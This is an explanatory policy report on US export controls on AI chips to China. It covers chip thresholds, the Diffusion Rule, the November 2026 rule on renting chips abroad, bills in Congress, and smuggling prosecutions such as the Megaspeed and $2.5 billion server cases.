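Nvidia responded with the H20, which fell outside every row of the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, just below 2,400, and its performance density is about 2.9, just below 3.2. But its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, higher than the H100's. Because inference relies heavily on memory, the H20 was much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, though it relented within months. The January 2026 rule limits memory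 bandwidth as well as TPP.

Publishing a threshold tells companies what they can build, but it also lets Nvidia design around it. Even so, each redesign so far has left China with a chip that was worse in some respect than the one it replaced. If BIS instead decided by letter, as it did with the H20, a company could spend years developing a chip and then find it had no market.

### The Diffusion Rule and its country caps

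The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. Earlier rules had mostly aimed to keep chips from China and countries under similar controls. The Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers that determined how much computing power they could import.

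The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips for use in those countries with few limits. The bottom tier, made up of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, stayed closed. Everyone else was in the middle, and this is where the caps applied:

- A buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using up any of its country's allowance.
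- Each country could import 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double this.
- A company that passed a security review could have far more, up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

Large cloud companies from the top tier could get a general authorisation to build in middle-tier countries without using up the national caps. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top tier and no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time.

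The caps were a reasonable way to limit how much computing power any one country could leak to China, since someone can smuggle legally imported chips there or rent them to Chinese customers. They also let the US government offer more chips to countries that agreed to protect them. And they would have kept the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries, since the default allowance was only about 7% of the computing power of New Carlisle.

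But the caps would have done little against smugglers willing to use several countries. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That amount would fit into the default allowances of 14 countries, and well over 100 countries had such an allowance. The caps would mostly have constrained countries that wanted very large sites. They would also have become tighter each year, because BIS fixed them in TPP for three years while the world's stock of AI compute kept growing.

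The diplomatic objection concerned which countries were put in the middle tier. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods move freely between all of them, so Poland and Portugal had caps while Germany and Spain did not. When the Trump administration abandoned the rule, BIS said it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon, a company that sells trade-compliance data. That is hard to dispute. Chip companies also argued that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers, which was less convincing, at least in the short term, because Huawei produces far less AI compute than Nvidia and has plenty of customers at home.

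### Eighteen months without a replacement

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would issue a replacement later. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May. BIS had still not formally repealed it by the middle of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

This caused confusion, because the Diffusion Rule had also rewritten older provisions. For a year, exporters were unsure whether BIS still required a licence to sell chips in the most powerful category to Chinese-owned buyers outside China. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. This requirement is one of the main barriers to Chinese purchases abroad. A legal note on Mondaq gives Singapore, the United Arab Emirates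 and Malaysia as examples of places where the need for a licence would depend on the buyer's ownership.

BIS sent a replacement final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

### Licences for five more countries

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally repealed the tiers, the caps and the control on model weights, and restored the older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Its best-known change is a new licence requirement for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order now requires this.

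BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion in those countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tougher licensing or a lower status in the export control system.

A large exception lets companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States receive chips in the five countries without this licence, provided the exporter reports the shipments. Amazon could equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or French company would need one for the same chips. The distinction has some basis in security, because BIS can more easily investigate and punish an American company. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over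 local competitors, which is likely to annoy the five governments.

The new system singles out far fewer countries than the Diffusion Rule and has no national caps. Most middle-tier countries are better off, but it is less clear whether a company in Malaysia is. Under the Diffusion Rule, it could have seen how many chips its country was entitled to, and small orders would not have counted towards the caps. Now it has to apply for a licence and wait for a decision. Officials are freer to respond to evidence of smuggling, but also freer to use licences as leverage in unrelated disputes.

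BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes the response of a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The administration released the text as Trump left on a trip that included a meeting with President Xi Jinping in China, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). The rule may change again, since BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

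### Bills in Congress

All of these rules came from the executive branch, which can change them quickly. The January 2026 policy took effect the day BIS published it, without public consultation, as the law allows. Many members of Congress want to write some of the limits into statute. They have attached three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

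The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Blackwell chips such as the B200 now face only a presumption of denial, which BIS could lift as it did for the H200, and the bill would remove that option. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act covers tracking chips after sale.

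The plan to include chip controls in the defence bill dates from the summer. By July, Beijing had protested that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The plan has also met opposition in the United States. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the former congressman Tiahrt (2026) argued that the controls would harm the American chip industry and that lawmakers should keep them out of the bill.

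The Senate Banking Committee was the last obstacle to including the bills in the defence bill until its chairman, Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) also credits criticism of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with winning support for the package. Members of both parties criticised him around a hearing at which the company's compliance with export law was at issue. Negotiators released the defence bill on 8 December with all three measures in it. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), it was due before the House Rules Committee the next day and would then go to both chambers for final votes.

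## Controls on renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can still rent them over the internet. For years US export law barely restricted this, and several of China's largest technology companies trained models on American chips in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 BIS began requiring a licence for larger rentals abroad, though not for rentals inside the United States.

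### Why renting stayed legal

US export controls apply when someone sends a product, software or technical data to another country. A customer who rents a chip receives none of these, because the chip stays where it is and the customer only sends it data and gets results back. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity in this way, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

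The opinion was 13 years old when the first AI chip controls arrived, and it meant that the controls depended far more on who owned the chips than on who used them. Under the headquarters test, a Shanghai company needed a licence to put its own chips in an Indonesian data centre. But an Indonesian company could buy the same chips and rent all of them to the Shanghai company, and the customer's identity did not trigger a licence requirement.

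Renting chips in a third country and renting them inside the United States were both legal, for different reasons. Someone has to export a chip before it can run in Indonesia, so BIS could always have made the export conditional on who would use the chip remotely. It chose not to, according to Noah Tan's Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). BIS has little power over who rents a chip in a Virginia data centre, because selling a chip to a company that operates in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

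Most known rentals are in third countries. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States too, but there is much less information about this. He suggests they prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

### What Chinese companies have rented

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. The following month Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. That is $80,000 per chip, well above the usual purchase price, but the rental fee also has to cover servers, power and a building.

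ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and the online retailer Alibaba have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Noah Tan, who gives no chip counts for either. In November 2026, the New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The Malaysian group YTL owns the site, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026). When one company owns the building, another runs the chips and a third uses them, it is hard for a chip supplier to know who the real customer is.

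At least eleven Chinese organisations with links to the state have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

The known rentals are small compared with Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling. Tencent's 15,000 B200s equal about 34,000 H100s, or roughly 5% of the smuggled total. But this is only one contract, and nobody has published a reliable total for rentals.

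### How section 744.24 works

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the US export regulations. It requires a licence for chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule does not require a licence for the rental itself.

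Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 1,000 H100s and plans to rent 800 of them to a company in Shenzhen. Japan is not one of the five countries for which the same rule created a general licence requirement, so a year earlier the supplier could have shipped the chips without a licence. Now it has to apply for one because the customer is in Shenzhen. The requirement also applies to anyone who later sends the chips to another country or transfers them within Japan. Morrison Foerster adds that the section covers AI servers and related software, and that the rule still applies when a controlled American chip is put inside a foreign product.

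American cloud companies have to comply too, because they are exempt only from the general requirement for the five countries. For example, Amazon's supplier would need a licence if Amazon planned to rent a large cluster in Malaysia to Tencent.

In US export law, a supplier's "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if the supplier deliberately avoids finding out. So a supplier that suspects the cloud company's main customer is Chinese cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS also requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The provision also covers indirect access, so adding an intermediary like Speedmatrix would not remove the need for a licence.

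The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of the chips the customers can access. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is about 330 chips. The table assumes that INF Tech's Blackwell chips are about as powerful as B200s.

| Case | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of threshold |
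|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | About 760 H100s or 330 B200s | 12 million | 1 |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | About 83 million | About 7 |
| Tencent in Japan | 15,000 B200s | About 540 million | About 45 |

The threshold is low. It is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer obtain per year without counting toward the national caps, and about a thousandth of the computing power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. Both rentals in the table are far above it.

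A customer below the threshold could still do a lot of computing by renting chips for longer, because TPP measures how fast the chips work, not how long they are rented. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. With 757 H100s, which are equally fast, the same work would take about five months instead of two. Frontier models now need far more computing power than V3, so the threshold is a more serious obstacle to training them.

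The rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centres", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's chips across several connected buildings. Linked data centres are networked so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to work out whether those sites count as linked, and to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

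A customer could also rent 300 B200s from each of eight unrelated companies. Each rental would be below the threshold, and each company might not know about the other seven. This would work better for inference than for training, which is hard to split between separate sites.

**Later changes of use.** The Japanese company might buy its 1,000 H100s to serve a local bank, then rent 800 of them to the Shenzhen company two years later, after the bank leaves. The original supplier did nothing wrong, but the new arrangement still needs a licence. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, must get it, even if they had no part in the original purchase. This matters because a chip can work for years and have many customers.

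**Existing rentals.** Data centres that provided more than the threshold to Chinese customers before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Operators that continue without one "face future export restrictions". An operator may therefore have to choose between keeping a Chinese customer with years left on its contract and being able to buy new American chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

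### How much the rule leaves open

BIS will review these applications case by case, which is more lenient than its treatment of sales. A Chinese company that wants to buy B200s faces a presumption of denial, but if it wants to rent them from a Japanese company, BIS will consider the supplier's application on its merits. The effect of the rule will depend on how many licences BIS grants, and BIS has not published a target or a cap.

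The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. That is reasonable for the software itself, but ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models, and the same chips can do both. An operator would have to check what ByteDance was using them for. Cloud providers have the technical ability to monitor their customers' work but generally say they do not, partly to protect privacy.

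The rule still does not cover renting out chips located in the United States. Its licence requirement applies to exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, and installing a chip in Virginia and renting it to Tencent involves none of these. The text is a little confusing on this point, with "overseas data centers" in the summary and "wherever located" in another passage. Noah Tan warned in May, before the rule came out, that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead.

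### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could close both gaps with the Remote Access Security Act, which would define remote access to controlled technology as an export. BIS could then regulate cloud services directly, including those in the United States. If it did, providers would have to check that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence, and BIS could seek civil and criminal penalties against those that broke the rules. BIS would have to write the regulations first, so the bill would not ban any rentals by itself.

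The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in 2024 as part of a package of measures on China, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version in 2025. The House has passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it still needs the Senate's approval. It is not one of the three chip bills that negotiators included in the annual defence bill in December 2026.

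The November rule makes the bill less urgent, since most of the known rentals are abroad. But only the bill would give BIS power over rentals in American data centres.

### Arguments for controlling rentals

The simplest argument for controlling rentals is that a model trained on rented chips in Johor works as well as one trained on the same chips in Shanghai, so it makes little sense to block the sale and allow the rental. BIS said the purpose of the November rule was to bring remote access closer into line with the controls on physical shipments. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as closing a gap that China had exploited for years.

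This is a strong argument for training, but renting differs from owning in some ways. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip in minutes, while the United States has no practical way to take back a chip that has reached Shanghai. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, also need chips on site. Consistency has also become harder to claim since January 2026, when BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of H200s to China.

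The second argument for restricting rentals is that it strengthens the US government's bargaining position with China. The Trump administration has used export licences in negotiations with Beijing, and secured continued access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending an expansion of its controls. A licence to buy an H200 is worth less to a Chinese company that can rent a more powerful B200 in Japan. Restricting rentals makes the licence more valuable, so the US government can ask for more in return.

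Rented chips appear to matter to Chinese developers. The Business Times has reported that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expects much longer gaps between its major models if it loses all access to chips abroad.

Noah Tan also makes a commercial argument. American AI companies have spent billions of dollars developing their models, and Chinese competitors that rent American chips could catch up sooner and take customers from them. Nvidia, however, argues that broad access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Both could be true, because broad access can help companies that sell chips while hurting those that sell models.

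### Arguments for restraint

INF Tech's cluster of 2,300 chips could train a capable model from scratch, though it could not compete with the largest American clusters. By TPP, it has about two and a half times the processing power of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. Some critics think the problem is too small to justify the cost. They understate what such a cluster can do when they argue, as Tan reports, that INF Tech's chips were enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one.

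Restricting rentals could also deprive US agencies of intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. If Chinese developers train their models with those providers, US agencies may be able to learn what the developers are building. How much the agencies learn is not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would justify leaving rentals unrestricted.

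The argument is stronger against the Remote Access Security Act than against the November rule. US agencies already found it harder to watch Chinese customers of Japanese or Indonesian providers than those using American data centres. If the rule pushes some of these customers into American data centres, the agencies may see more than before, and the government will find it easier to cut the customers off. BIS has not said that it intends this, and the policy would be awkward to defend in Congress.

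Tan also describes a case for waiting. The United States can cut off rentals quickly, but only once, so it might do better to save the threat until Chinese AI becomes more dangerous. Case-by-case review partly addresses this concern, because BIS can grant licences now and refuse them later. But Chinese companies now know they could lose access, so they have a reason to prepare.

Retaliation is a more immediate danger. In 2025, the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. China responded to this and to American tariffs with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year, but China still controls 93% of the world's production of magnets, which American defence companies need.

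China objected to the new rule the day after BIS released it. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going ahead. Neither statement named a specific measure. China could still respond, perhaps once Chinese companies start losing their rentals because of the February deadline.

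Restrictions could also push data centres towards Chinese chips. Checking customers costs money, and an operator that wants to keep its Chinese tenants could avoid the American rules by installing Huawei chips. It would struggle to get them now because Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to export, but the risk will grow if that shortage ends. Southeast Asia's co-location market, in which data centres rent out space, power and cooling for other companies' servers, is forecast to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years.

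Enforcement may be the weakest part of the policy. Customers can hide behind shell companies and disguise their location, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that BIS is already stretched by its work on physical exports. Cloud companies will do most of the checking, and they lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away.

### How Malaysia has responded

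Malaysia has a lot to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Investors reacted at once. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company tied to the sector, fell by as much as 19.35% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

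Malaysia's government told data centres to comply with the rule but was unsure what it required. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule applied to data centres that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). He planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once the United States had formally explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported similar calls for guidance and support for companies.

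On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that US companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. But he would not agree to terms that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His answer was mainly about chip manufacturing, so it is unclear how far Malaysia would go to stop a data centre in Johor from renting Nvidia chips to Alibaba.

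The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that Johari asked the United States the same day for the names of the importers, because Malaysia does not have proper records of who buys advanced chips in the country. BIS has threatened penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, but it is better placed than Malaysia to know where the chips went. It will receive licence applications from suppliers, and Stan notes that shipments to American-owned companies under the five-country exemption require monthly reports. Unless BIS shares some of that information, Malaysian officials will struggle to find the data centres they are supposed to inspect.

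## Resellers, smuggling and enforcement

Like Malaysian officials, Nvidia often does not know where its AI chips end up, because several other companies usually handle them before anyone uses them. US export law holds each seller responsible for what it knows about its customers, so smuggling can succeed even when most of the companies involved have obeyed the law.

### From chipmaker to user

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Super Micro Computer and Dell. A typical server holds eight chips. Server makers sell directly to large customers and often reach smaller ones through distributors, which hold stock and arrange credit. The next buyer may be a specialist cloud company, or neocloud, which rents out AI chips and offers few other services. It puts the servers in its own building or pays a data centre landlord for space, power and cooling.

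Specialist clouds are private compute brokers. A new one can place very large orders if a lender or future tenant finances them, so that lender or tenant may have more say over the chips than the cloud that ordered them.

| Company | Whom it deals with | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Server makers, large clouds | Who buys the finished servers |
| Server maker | Distributors, cloud companies | Where a distributor's customer sends them |
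| Distributor | Cloud companies, smaller resellers | Whether the buyer keeps them |
| Specialist cloud | Tenants | Who owns or pays the tenant |
| Landlord | The cloud company | What is in the servers and who uses them |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said this happened after the chips had passed through server makers to data centres and cloud providers (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said the end users were "not my customers". He also blamed leakage from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

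Huang is right that the worst gap is further down the supply chain. Once a distributor or cloud company has taken delivery, it can move the servers, and the chipmaker has no contract with whoever receives them next. Until November 2026, a small Southeast Asian company could also have had an innocent reason to order far more chips than its local customers needed, because it could lawfully rent them to Chinese customers.

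But Nvidia can do more than this defence implies. It can refuse to supply a company and tell its customers to do the same, and server makers that depend on its chips have good reason to comply.

### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

The largest estimate, Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents, is a cumulative total of computing power up to the end of 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used public reports of smuggling to estimate in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had entered China unlawfully in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of 140,000.

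A narrower Financial Times investigation in July 2025 used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew of the deals. It found that at least $1 billion worth of controlled Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months. If servers cost about $40,000 per chip, that is about 25,000 chips. Both figures are minimums because they include only the trade that reporters could document.

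These figures are roughly compatible. Most of the best chips available in 2024 were H100s or similar, so 140,000 of them would account for about a fifth of Epoch AI's total. Smugglers could have brought in much of the rest in 2025, when Blackwell chips became available, because a B200 counts as more than two H100s.

US prosecutors allege that one group diverted servers worth about $2.5 billion, which allows a rough check on these estimates. At $40,000 per chip, that would be more than 60,000 chips, or about a tenth of Epoch AI's total. If the allegation is true, a national total in the hundreds of thousands is much more plausible than the think tank's lowest estimate of 10,000 chips for all of 2024.

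The estimates could still be far too high or too low. A batch of chips that passes through three resellers can be counted more than once because it appears in three reports, while successful smuggling may be missed because it leaves few records.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a specialist cloud company in Singapore, reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company two years earlier. Under the headquarters test, it would have needed a licence for its chips if it still had a Chinese parent.

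The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

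This timeline comes from the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The two departments released it on 17 November 2026, five days after Huang resigned from Nvidia, which has since reinstated him. Commerce had paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

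Megaspeed says it takes export controls "extremely seriously" and has cooperated with the US authorities. It has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. A reliable inventory would be valuable evidence because investigators could compare it with Nvidia's sales records. However, the law firm is working for Megaspeed, so it is not an independent inspector.

Singapore police and customs officers began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over suspected false declarations in server purchases. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. Evertiq reports that the police concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence. However, they warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information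 about her role in the company.

On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China for Megaspeed and other customers, some with ties to the Chinese military. This seems to have been the first time prosecutors formally linked Megaspeed to alleged smuggling. The indictment does not charge Megaspeed itself.

The US government's slowness is hard to defend completely. BIS can put a company on the Entity List or send suppliers an "is informed" letter, telling them they need a licence to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia says BIS did neither with Megaspeed. That left Nvidia free to keep selling for at least five months after the investigation began, and possibly for more than a year. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting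 Megaspeed sooner.

Investigators had reasons to wait. A public listing would have warned the people under investigation, who might have moved chips or destroyed records. Officials also needed evidence, and Singapore's police had not found enough to bring a charge even after a year. An "is informed" letter would have been a reasonable compromise, because BIS can send one privately to the main suppliers.

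Congress is trying to find out what the government told Nvidia. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and asked for a list of every such letter since January 2025. His committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed have also raised questions. Huang told House investigators on 1 December that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to the committee's Republican majority, he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. One would expect Nvidia to have better records on a customer that spent billions of dollars. Two days later he told senators that Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes, according to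 a Fortune report that Oreskovic cites. However, a Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

### The $2.5 billion server case

The December indictment expanded a case that began in March 2026. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prosecutors accused three men of conspiring to send American-assembled servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked for the company; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

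Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in April, but Sun signed a plea agreement in September, according to Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*. The new defendant is Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors allege that he paid for servers on Megaspeed's behalf, used his own companies to hide the real customers' identities, and helped coordinate shipments to China. Liaw is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao remain fugitives, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison, according to Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*.

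If the allegations are true, the server maker's compliance system partly worked. The company put a hold on sales to Megaspeed in late February 2025, according to the summary of the charges in *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). But prosecutors say the orders continued through other buyers. In one alleged deal, Liaw told a broker to use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips, and ship them to Megaspeed. At eight chips each, those servers would hold more than 8,000 chips, at least ten times BIS's new threshold for remote access.

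Compliance staff can usually stop a sale to a suspicious stranger, but this is much harder when a founder of their own company wants the sale. The server maker also placed its hold about four months before Nvidia did, and one company's hold does not stop another from selling.

Prosecutors say the group used dummy servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had left for China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). An inspector who only counts servers learns little about whether they contain working chips.

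### Other prosecutions

By 17 November 2026, the Justice Department had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The table lists three of the main American cases and one from Singapore.

| Case | Goods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, March and December 2026 | About $2.5 billion worth of servers | One plea agreement, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
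| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s | A company and its owner pleaded guilty |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s, plus later orders that officials stopped | Prosecutors charged four people |
| Singapore, February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | Prosecutors charged three men with fraud |

The New York case is about 15 times larger than the Texas one by value. The alleged smugglers in the Texas and Florida cases were mostly small trading companies, while those in the New York case included a founder of a major supplier.

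Prosecutions can deter people who have assets, families or careers in the United States, but they do less to deter a Chinese buyer, since China does not extradite its own citizens. They also come late. If a server left for China in April 2025, its owner had already used it for 20 months by the time prosecutors announced the December charges.

Commerce also cites an eighteen-fold increase in its monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers every kind of export violation, so it is poor evidence of how well BIS is controlling AI chips.

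### What BIS can inspect

BIS has several hundred employees to control exports of everything from chips to machine tools. Congress gave it $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and raised this to $235 million for 2026. The 2026 budget is about a twentieth of what Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia chips.

BIS checks exported goods mainly through about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. They make end-use checks, visiting buyers to see whether the goods are there and being used as declared. In 2025 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security. BIS can send agents from the United States for a major case, as it did for Megaspeed, but it cannot visit every warehouse and data centre in the region often enough to notice when servers leave.

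BIS's workload is also growing, because the November 2026 rule requires many more licences. If officers approve applications without checking the buyers, the licensing requirement achieves little beyond creating records. Those records would still help investigators, who would no longer have to ask Nvidia who bought the chips.

More inspectors would help, especially with better information about where to go. Employees of distributors and cloud companies often know about a suspicious order long before an official does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports. This is a cheap way to find cases, but it would produce some false reports, and a whistleblower in Malaysia or China would take a much greater risk than one in Texas.

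### What Singapore and Malaysia add

American officials need local help to enter a building in Singapore or Malaysia, question staff and seize records. Neither government automatically enforces US export law. Singapore has said it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but it prosecutes people who deceive suppliers or customs officers on its territory.

Charging fraud makes some cases easier to prove. In the fraud case from February 2025, prosecutors allege that the defendants lied to server makers about who would use the servers. They can prove that without showing that any chips reached China. Evertiq reports that Singapore has charged several people over AI server purchases since early 2025. Fraud law is less useful if a buyer tells the truth at the time of sale and sends the servers elsewhere a year later.

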